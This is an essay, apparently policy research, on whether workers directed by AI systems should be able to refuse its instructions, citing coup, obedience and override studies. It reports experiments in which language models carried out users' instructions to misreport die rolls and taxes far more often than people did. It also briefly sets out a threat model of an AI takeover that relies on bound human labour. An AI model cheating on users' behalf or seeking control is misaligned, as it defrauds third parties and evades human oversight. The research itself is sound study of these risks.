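Rulers who want to do something unlawful have usually needed many people to do it for them. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that dependence on soldiers, civil servants and workers has restrained even dictators. They fear that a leader could replace such people with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and then no longer need anyone's support.

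Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They think states and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. The police and the army tie a government to its population in two ways. If a government does too much harm to the people it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Those forces can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals.

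Both papers are mainly about AI that replaces people. An AI that directs soldiers leaves them in place, so part of the check on the government remains. They still have families among the population, and they can desert, leak plans or work slowly. If enough of them turn against the government at once, penalties designed for individuals stop working.

The check that refusal places on particular orders is more fragile. A system that records every movement can detect a refusal immediately and reassign the task. It can also divide an operation so finely that nobody carrying it out recognises it. One person parks a lorry across a road, another turns off a phone mast and a third unlocks a door, and none of them has an obvious reason to object. Human plotters can divide work too, but they need trusted staff to plan the pieces and pass them on. For orders like these, making people unable to refuse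 can remove nearly as much of the check as replacing them.

Binding people may also be possible sooner than replacing them with robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to speed up physical production in stages, starting with AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. This stage would probably come before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. They also suggest that AI direction could make workers more interchangeable. If so, each worker's refusal would matter less.

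At that stage, the need for human cooperation would also be a check on the AI. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. Until robots can build and run it, an AI pursuing its own aims would need people to do the work. Those workers might stop the AI if they could refuse, but they would be much less of an obstacle if they had to follow every instruction from their headsets.

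These forecasts may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The concern about people who cannot refuse depends less on that assumption, since employers already use software to direct staff.

A more basic difficulty is that officials can use the same power against a legitimate government. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Discretion also leaves room for bribery and favouritism, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI administration might reduce low-level corruption. Letting officers refuse only unlawful instructions would help, but they would still have to decide what was unlawful before any court did. The argument from power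 is therefore strongest for orders that are plainly illegal and hard to reverse, such as an order to fire on a crowd, and weak for routine administration.

### How many people have to refuse

Refusal can work as a check even though most people obey most orders. Suppose an unlawful operation can't go ahead without all 50 of its officers, each of whom would refuse with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so at least one would refuse, and stop the operation, about 92% of the time.

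The 92% figure holds only if the officers decide independently. If they have all taken a course that taught them the system is never wrong, or all face dismissal for refusing, they will tend to comply together. In the extreme case, all 50 make the same choice, and the probability of any refusal falls to 5%. Suppose instead that in four operations out of five a common threat cuts each officer's chance of refusing to 1%, while in the fifth the chance is 21%. The average is still 5%, but the probability that at least one officer refuses falls to about 52%. A system that keeps records of past refusals could lower it further by giving such tasks to the people least likely to object.

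The same arithmetic applies to legitimate operations. If officers mistakenly refuse 5% of legitimate instructions, an operation that needs all 50 officers to comply will also fail 92% of the time. No organisation could work that way, so there is good reason to let a willing colleague take over when an officer refuses.

Counting refusals would separate right orders from wrong ones much better. Suppose, as in the cost model, that officers refuse 40% of wrong instructions and 5% of right ones. A rule that halted an operation once ten of the 50 officers had refused would stop more than 99% of wrong operations and fewer than one in 1,000 right ones. This too requires officers to judge independently, and the person who gave the order must not control the count.

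Some legal scholars would build refusal into the AI instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that such an agent would bear legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give agents any official power, they should verify that the agents obey the law even when instructed to break it.

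Law-following AI would be a useful addition to human refusal but a poor substitute for it. It would protect officers from some unlawful instructions by not issuing them. It could still issue lawful instructions that are mistaken, such as an instruction to sell a warehouse for a tenth of its value. Copies of one AI model are also likely to miss the same mistakes, so 50 copies would give much less protection than 50 independent people.

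### Keeping responsibility with someone who could have acted otherwise

People normally blame someone only for what that person could have avoided. If Brandt cannot decline an instruction, responsibility for a wrongful denial should belong to whoever designed the process or made her follow it. In practice, people may still blame her because her name is on the letter.

She would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

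One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work. The aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots control without the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

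The official report described problems with the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the pilots' mistakes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they monitored systems more than they flew. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

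Elish regards this as more than ordinary scapegoating because the rules help produce it. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, no matter how much of the flying the software does. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

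Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain had also been the technicians' only way of knowing about the malfunction. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly concerns public perceptions of blame in the United States, so it shows how a moral crumple zone can form but not how often this happens.

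A right to refuse could put responsibility where it belongs, but it could also make the crumple zone worse. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver's job was to take over in an emergency, so on paper she could have prevented the death. Within about a week the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. The driver had been looking down, and police said she was streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was not paying attention, but Uber had given her the task of watching a machine for hours and then reacting in seconds, which people are known to do badly.

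Brandt's insurer could similarly announce that staff may refuse any instruction, but give them only 40 seconds per file and cut their bonuses when they refuse. If a wrongful denial reached the newspapers, the insurer could truthfully say that Brandt had been free to stop it. A right to refuse that officers cannot realistically use may leave them worse off than no right at all, because without one they at least have an excuse.

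That excuse covers only officers who would have refused if they could. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided, if he would have done it anyway for his own reasons. An officer who enjoys denying claims is therefore still responsible for denying them, even if the software gives him no other option.

### Protecting the officer's freedom

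The other three functions concern what refusal does for the organisation, the public or the fair distribution of blame. Refusal may also matter to the officer as a person with plans of her own. *Freedom under algorithms* (Donoghue, 2025, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) starts from the idea that people express who they are by making choices. They can do this only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will lead to, which Donoghue calls the foresight condition. Someone who orders the healthiest dish in a restaurant but always receives a random one makes a choice, but it has no effect on her health.

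Donoghue argues that algorithmic management threatens this foresight. The outputs of machine-learning systems are hard to predict, and making the systems better at handling new situations tends to make them less predictable. Workers also lose the social knowledge that helps them anticipate a human boss, such as how the boss treated a colleague last month or whether today is a bad day to ask for time off.

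Donoghue interviewed a courier who had a difficult first shift for Amazon Flex in central London. As it grew late, the courier returned about a dozen parcels to the depot instead of ringing people's doorbells. Amazon then sent an apparently automated email saying that it expected couriers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier replied asking for leniency on a first shift and received much the same answer. A human might have been just as strict, but the courier could have asked a manager beforehand.

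A right to refuse can be useless when people cannot predict how a refusal will be treated. Uber drivers have a contractual right to turn down trips, and the company's policy is not to penalise drivers who cancel for safety reasons. Donoghue cites research in which drivers nevertheless accepted passengers who seemed dangerous, because they feared deactivation. They could not tell whether the system would follow that policy.

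Donoghue argues that better explanations would not solve this, because AI explanations usually come after the decision, when the driver has already lost the work, and the system may have changed before she can use what she learned. He also argues that workers learn to predict an unfair human manager and can challenge one through a union or an employment tribunal. But his interviews compare self-employed platform couriers with employees who had access to unions and tribunals. Some of the difference in security must come from employment status, and a unionised employee managed by an algorithm might have much of the same protection.

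The foresight condition also supports predictability more directly than it supports refusal. A platform could publish a fixed charge of €20 for every refusal and never depart from it. Its couriers could then foresee what a refusal would cost, but those who need the €20 still couldn't afford to refuse. Explaining why they are unfree requires a different theory, such as the republican view, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them. Donoghue mentions this view but builds his argument on foresight. The republican argument gives refusal a clearer purpose, which is to limit the manager's power, but the argument applies to human managers as well.

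Letting people refuse an AI's instructions may also come to mean forgoing a large gain in output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute roughly a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organisations and another doubling to people moving from cognitive to manual work. They call their paper a rough research note, and concede in a footnote that the gain might mean losing "freedom and other things we hold dear".

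A right to refuse would not eliminate all of that gain, because people could still change jobs and companies could still plan better. The first doubling is the part that depends most on workers following instructions, and it is also doubtful. It uses the output of the very best workers to estimate what ordinary ones could produce under AI direction, but some of the difference probably comes from strength, practice or motivation, which advice through a headset may not supply.

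Even a modest gain could put pressure on employers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand control to AI. An employer who valued her staff's freedom to refuse might then be unable to preserve it if her competitors did not allow it. A law that applied to every employer in a country would remove her disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. If obedience to AI raises output substantially, the power to compel it could be part of that advantage.

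## Experiments: do people obey an AI that gives them orders?

The cost model in the last section assumed that officers refuse 40% of wrong instructions and 5% of right ones. Nobody has measured these rates for people who work under AI systems, but experiments by psychologists and economists give some idea of them. In most of these experiments, either a machine or a person gives volunteers the same instruction, and the researchers compare how many obey in each case.

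### Pointless rules, electric shocks and dull work

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press "Stop" at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. About half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others learned that another user of the recruitment website had.

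Of the 487 people given ChatGPT's rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of the 490 given the human's rule. With samples this large, the results suggest that any real difference is smaller than 6.7 percentage points, which Suri and colleagues treat as negligible. Participants had to identify who set the rule before they could play, so they had not overlooked its source.

It is less clear that anyone was obeying ChatGPT, because people may simply respect rules. The human rule-setter was a stranger with no authority either, and related work by the same team found similar compliance when the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally or an opponent. People also care what others think. In the ChatGPT case, 44% said they would follow the rule if almost nobody disapproved of breaking it, and 74% said they would if almost everybody disapproved. An insurer might therefore get much of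 the obedience it wants by making obedience look normal. The stakes were also lower than they appear, because the game affected a participant's pay only if a random draw picked it from four tasks.

An order to hurt somebody is a harder test. In the 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man in the next room stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, according to the magazine The Psychologist, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a button labelled "Danger: severe shock".

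Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a robot in the place of the professor in Milgram's experiment. They used a shortened procedure that ends at the tenth button, supposedly 150 volts, because ethics rules no longer allow the full one. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons, both when a robot gave the orders and when a professor did. Two of the 20 people in each group refused, and both who refused the robot stopped at the eighth button.

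This is good evidence that most people will obey such a robot, but weak evidence that it has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for obedience to the robot is about 70% to 97%. A standard test would have found a significant difference from the professor's 18 out of 20 only if 11 or fewer people had obeyed the robot. The figure for human authority is better supported, because *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), a later experiment at the same Polish university, also found 90% obedience in its standard condition, with 40 people and a human in charge.

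Robots get less obedience when the work is long and dull. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* describes an experiment in which people changed the extensions of computer files, one after another. A humanoid robot or a human urged them on if they seemed reluctant, for example by pausing for more than ten seconds. Among participants supervised by the robot, 63% obeyed, compared with 75% of those supervised by the human. People under the robot took an average of 82 seconds per file and changed 224 files, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under the human. An earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba used the same kind of task and found a wider gap, with 46% obeying a small robot and 86% obeying a human.

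Military cadets, who train to follow orders, also deferred more to a human than to a robot. In a 2021 experiment by Haring and colleagues, cadets practised spotting targets in blurry radar images while a coach encouraged them to continue. They kept going for about 28 minutes with a human coach and about 8 to 11 minutes with a robot.

People who work slowly for a robot are withholding some of their effort without refusing its orders. This may be the safest form of resistance for officers who cannot refuse openly, although software that times their work on every file would detect the delay.

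### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI than from a human. The effect depended partly on age and on how readily a person generally complies without dissent.

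Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow *ethical* advice less when it comes from an AI. They attribute this to lower evaluation apprehension, or less worry about what an AI supervisor will think of them. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an AI supervisor has less moral influence in either direction, rather than that people listen to their conscience more when a machine is in charge. An AI would then be worse than a human manager both at getting staff to cheat customers and at getting them to stop.

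### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether it matters that a machine gives the order. One possible reason is that Suri and colleagues' rule was harmless, which gave participants no moral reason to refuse, while Lanz and colleagues' instructions were unethical. But the shocks in the Milgram procedure appeared to hurt someone, and 90% of participants still obeyed the robot. That experiment was too small to rule out a difference of the kind Lanz and colleagues found. A proper test would vary both the source of the order and the harm it does within one experiment. Suri and colleagues suggest testing more morally serious rules next.

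Physical presence may also partly explain why people obey a robot. In an experiment published in 2011, people were more likely to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book into a bin, when a robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. Presence may therefore have increased obedience to the robot in the Milgram procedure. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the robot in the Polish file experiment was also physically present, and people did less work for it than for a human. Most AI systems that direct staff have no body, so results from humanoid robots may overstate how much social pressure these systems exert.

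In their fourth experiment, Lanz and colleagues attached real incentives to the choice and again found more resistance to the AI. This makes it unlikely that people resist an AI only in hypothetical situations, where defiance has no consequences.

Researchers have also examined whether people think the supervisor has a mind. This perception helped explain the difference in Lanz and colleagues' first experiment. Their next two experiments varied it directly, one between two AI supervisors and the other between two human supervisors. Xu and colleagues found that people followed an AI's ethical advice more when it seemed more human. An employer might therefore increase obedience by giving its system a name and a voice. The evidence from robots is less consistent. A literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) lists several experiments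 in which making a robot more human-like did not significantly affect compliance.

Legitimacy may matter more than appearance. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot persuaded people to change their answers more often when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson explained that people must believe an authority is legitimate before they accept its influence. The review cites conflicting work, including an experiment in which people complied more with a robot they thought had greater authority than the experimenter. It also cites evidence that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish.

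In a real job, an AI's authority comes from the employer. Hanna Brandt doesn't have to believe that the claims system has any right to command her, because its instructions count as the insurer's. Experiments in which an AI has to establish its own authority therefore probably understate how readily staff would obey an AI that their employer had put in charge.

### People and language models told to cheat

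*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and machines respond to orders from people, whereas in the experiments above the orders come from machines. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned more money, so the most dishonest instruction was to report a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 human agents, who had a financial incentive to follow them.

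A second version of the experiment, about tax, had 869 human agents. Participants earned money, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross, so full cheating meant declaring nothing.

Across the two versions, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll version and 60% in the tax version. In the die-roll version, people and models alike followed almost all honest instructions, so a general unwillingness to cooperate does not explain why people followed fewer of the instructions to cheat. The difference between people and models persisted when the researchers gave each the instructions worded for the other.

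An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, reduced the models' cheating much more than a general reminder about fairness did. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are now old, and current models may behave quite differently, so the results about people are likely to remain valid for longer.

Those results support the argument that organisations lose a check on misconduct when they replace staff with obedient software. They also suggest that people can tell right instructions from wrong ones better than was assumed in the cost model. But reporting a six for every roll is obviously dishonest. Most mistaken instructions look like ordinary ones, and an officer can refuse them only if she notices the mistake.

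Most people refused to fake a die roll, while 90% of people in another experiment were willing to give a stranger electric shocks. The experiments differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that the people asked to fake a die roll did not have to refuse anyone face to face.

### The cost of open defiance

Milgram thought that his volunteers dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped in front of the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites a 2024 analysis by Künstler, which found that on average 11% of people completed the procedure in conditions where they could stop without a direct clash, and 55% in conditions where they could not. The conditions also differed in other ways, so confrontation may not explain the entire gap.

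People can't be rude to software in the same way, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that people worry less about an AI supervisor's opinion. But an employer can easily bring the confrontation back. If Brandt had to ring her team leader and explain herself each time she refused, she would face much the same awkwardness as Milgram's volunteers. She would find it easier to press a button that sent the file to a reviewer without a conversation. The design of the refusal procedure could therefore matter as much as the formal right to refuse.

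Obedience also depends on how the authority phrases its demands. Milgram's experimenter had four set replies for volunteers who hesitated. The first three were requests or suggestions, and they generally worked. The fourth was that the volunteers had no choice but to continue, and those who heard it always refused. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* argues that people rebelled partly because the experimenter had promised they could withdraw at any time. Brandt's insurer has made no such promise, so if her manager told her she had no choice, she would have less reason to feel cheated and more reason to believe it.

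Orders may also change how people experience what they do. Milgram proposed that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and don't feel fully responsible. In 2016 Caspar and colleagues tested a related idea without relying on people to explain their own motives. Volunteers could press a key to hurt or fine a partner for a small gain, and a tone followed each press. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel in control. The volunteers judged the gap to be longer when an experimenter told them which key to press than when they chose for themselves, which suggests that orders reduced their sense of agency.

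A weaker sense of agency could make a harmful instruction easier to carry out, but it doesn't remove all feeling of responsibility. Milgram asked his volunteers afterwards to divide the blame, and those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

*Becoming a teacher* tried to strengthen people's sense of responsibility. All 80 participants tested the "student" and gave him the shocks, but half of them taught him the material first. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who had not. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter also had to prompt those who had taught significantly more often. If the effect is real, officers who know the people affected by their decisions will hesitate more. An insurer that wanted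 its denials to go out smoothly would then have a reason to stop Brandt from talking to customers before she pressed the button.

### AI managers that rate and pay people

A manager can also influence people without giving them orders. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating set the player's pay. The manager was a human, a human advised by an AI, or one of two AIs. One AI applied rules about how quickly a player progressed towards the pickaxe, and the other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos.

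| Who rated the workers | Beginner (no pay) | Intermediate (20 cents) | Advanced (50 cents) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | not applicable |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI using rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

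The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, yet its workers felt just as fairly treated and showed no clear loss of motivation. Workers under a human manager thought a rating less fair when it fell below their own opinion of themselves, but this mattered less under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as impersonal, so they do not take a low rating as disrespect. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", because anger at unfair pay normally helps to restrain managers.

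The result is narrower than the paper's title implies. Each worker had only one type of manager, so no worker's pay fell from 29 cents to 18, and workers could not talk to each other. The rule-based AI was much less likely than a human manager to rate workers above their own estimate, but not clearly more likely to rate them below it. People may not resent missing a generous rating they never expected. The other AI, which rated nearly half its workers as beginners and paid about 60% less than human managers, did make its workers feel less fairly treated and less motivated. The participants were also mostly young men, and they did about 40 minutes of work that they did not depend on for a living.

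Even so, the experiment shows how AI management could make people less likely to consider refusing at all. Workers who don't feel wronged have little reason to object, and those who cannot compare their pay may never find out that they were wronged. An AI manager's stated gender can also affect how people judge it. In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) randomly assigned teams of three to a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of no stated gender, and found that people applied some of their gender bias about human managers to the AI ones.

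People behave differently when they can talk to each other and have somebody to appeal to. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* of how Wikipedia introduced ClueBot in 2010. The bot removed edits it classified as vandalism and caught about 70% of vandalism. Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders. After editors objected to a bot that could overrule them, the developers refined its rules and limited its authority, and Wikipedia created formal ways to challenge its decisions. The bot's error rate fell over time.

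This study was not an experiment, and it was about Wikipedia's volunteer editors, although news coverage may give the impression that employees rebelled against a machine boss. Nobody could dismiss the editors, and a committee already existed that could tell the developers what to change. Thatcher calls the process a "bot-human-bot negotiation". Brandt and her colleagues might have just as many objections to the claims system, but they would need a similar committee, and protection from retaliation, to get the same result.

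### Volunteers are not bound officers

The people in these experiments could refuse instructions and leave. In the teacher experiment, the researchers told participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep their payment. Someone who disobeyed lost a few dollars at most, or had an uncomfortable moment with a stranger. None of them risked a job, a career or a court martial. The experiments therefore did not test people in the position of these officers, who cannot refuse instructions.

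Penalties probably make officers more obedient than volunteers, but the laboratory may exaggerate obedience in other ways. Volunteers usually have no experience of the task, may trust a university not to let them hurt anyone, and have only minutes to decide. Brandt has handled hundreds of claims, and if she receives the same bad instruction every week, she has time to think about what to do. She also has evidence that the instruction is mistaken, which most of these experiments don't give their volunteers. An exception is *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, which studied people cooking under the direction of a supervisor robot that made errors. It illustrates this with a participant who asks whether the robot might be wrong, double-checks the recipe and then puts the wrong ingredient in the pot anyway. One case proves little, but this was not simple automation bias, because the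 participant doubted the instruction before following it.

Being a subordinate may increase obedience even without a specific threat. *Feeling Obliged to Follow* asked 615 full-time employees to follow a rule that helped an organisation but was potentially unethical. Some were first prompted to think about work, and others about their private lives. Thinking about work increased compliance among people who readily accept differences in power (a high "power distance orientation"). However, the experiment took place online, and nobody's actual employer gave the order.

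*LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (Chen, 2026) registers a field experiment that goes further by studying workers in their own workplace, a shrimp farm in China. The trial was planned for July to 1 November 2026, and the registration predates it, so there are no results in it. Unlike in Brandt's study, human managers give the orders and the AI only recommends when to harvest. Workers see the same recommendations as their managers, and for some ponds they can also ask a chatbot to explain the reasoning. Chen planned to measure how often workers depart from a manager's order when the AI disagrees with it.

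The trial could show whether an AI's explanation gives workers the confidence, or the excuse, to disobey a human boss. Workers in both groups receive the AI's recommendations, so the trial cannot test whether the recommendations themselves have that effect. The trial is small, with 12 ponds and 67 planned observations, so only a large effect would be easy to detect.

The experiments did not directly test officers who were bound to obey, but they give some idea of what binding adds. Most volunteers followed ChatGPT's rule, and nearly all followed the robot's orders, though nobody threatened them. Penalties for refusal therefore change the behaviour of a minority, but that minority can be decisive. If each of the 50 officers in the earlier example decided independently and had a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order, as in the shock experiments, the chance of at least one refusal would be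 more than 99%. If penalties cut each officer's chance of refusing to 1%, the chance of at least one refusal would fall to about 39%, although average obedience would rise only from 90% to 99%.

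## Override data: what happens when people may depart from the system

Some employers, courts and public agencies let staff override an AI system, and a few have given researchers records of what happened when staff could do so. Unlike most of the obedience experiments, these records cover people doing their real jobs. They also help show whether an organisation loses useful judgement by making a system's decisions binding, as it does if staff usually improve on the system when they depart from it. If their departures usually make things worse, the organisation has at least one good reason to bind them.

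### How to tell whether an override was right

To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what the system recommended, what the person chose, and how each choice would have turned out. The outcomes are difficult to compare because only one of the choices is carried out.

An American bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or waits for trial in jail, often after seeing an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. If the judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court soon learns whether that was a mistake. It doesn't learn this when the judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

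Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have offended if released. Depending on whether one assumes none, all or some number in between, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

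They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score. The defendants these lenient judges release resemble those whom stricter judges jail, so their behaviour shows roughly what the jailed defendants would have done. Where no judge releases everyone, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if one did.

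Researchers also had to separate poor predictions from different aims, since a judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants fewer people in jail. Suppose she releases 80 of every 100 defendants. A fair test compares the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate expected among the 80 whom the algorithm scores as safest. If her rate is higher, she identified the risky defendants less well than the algorithm did, and leniency can't explain the difference because both release the same number.

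### Judges, managers and merchants who did worse

The judges in this city overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

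The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from facts the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

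Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones, so a court could not rely on them to decide which judges may override. The setting also made human judgement hard. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant.

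Hiring managers have more chance to learn about the people they assess, but their overrides have a poor record too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 companies that recruited for low-skilled service jobs and introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating. The paper counts an exception whenever a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job.

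Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after companies introduced the test. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. This was expensive because the median worker stayed 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. At the companies that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers were trading long service for fast work.

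The hiring data do not record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took other jobs looks the same as one who rejected them. The companies also did not choose at random which managers would make exceptions, so managers who made many may have differed in other ways from those who made few.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides more directly in an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A tool that learns from past sales has the least data on these products.

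### Child-welfare staff who noticed a fault

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software error in an algorithm used by the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody calls the hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the algorithm has shown the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk calls "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

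Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers had sent investigators to 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but to only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

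They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The visits largely confirmed their judgment. Social workers took on more than half of the investigated families whose risk the software had underestimated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

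De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. The workers could still open the county's records, which contained family history the score had missed, and they had learned the job before the algorithm existed. Recruits who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

The workers' corrections were also one-sided. Outside the highest band, they did not clearly correct scores that were too high. This may be because an unnecessary visit upsets a family, but a call worker who leaves a report uninvestigated may be blamed if the child is later hurt. Not every investigation under a mistaken label was an error, since a call can justify a visit for reasons that the score leaves out.

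The bail judges overruled an algorithm that was working normally, whereas the call workers were often overruling one that was broken. An organisation's records from an ordinary month may make overrides look harmful, because the system is mostly right and staff who depart from it are mostly wrong. Overrides are valuable when the system fails, as when a database starts returning zeros. If an insurer removed Hanna Brandt's "change outcome" field after a year of good data, she could not use it to correct outcomes if the data later went wrong.

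### Combining people with better models

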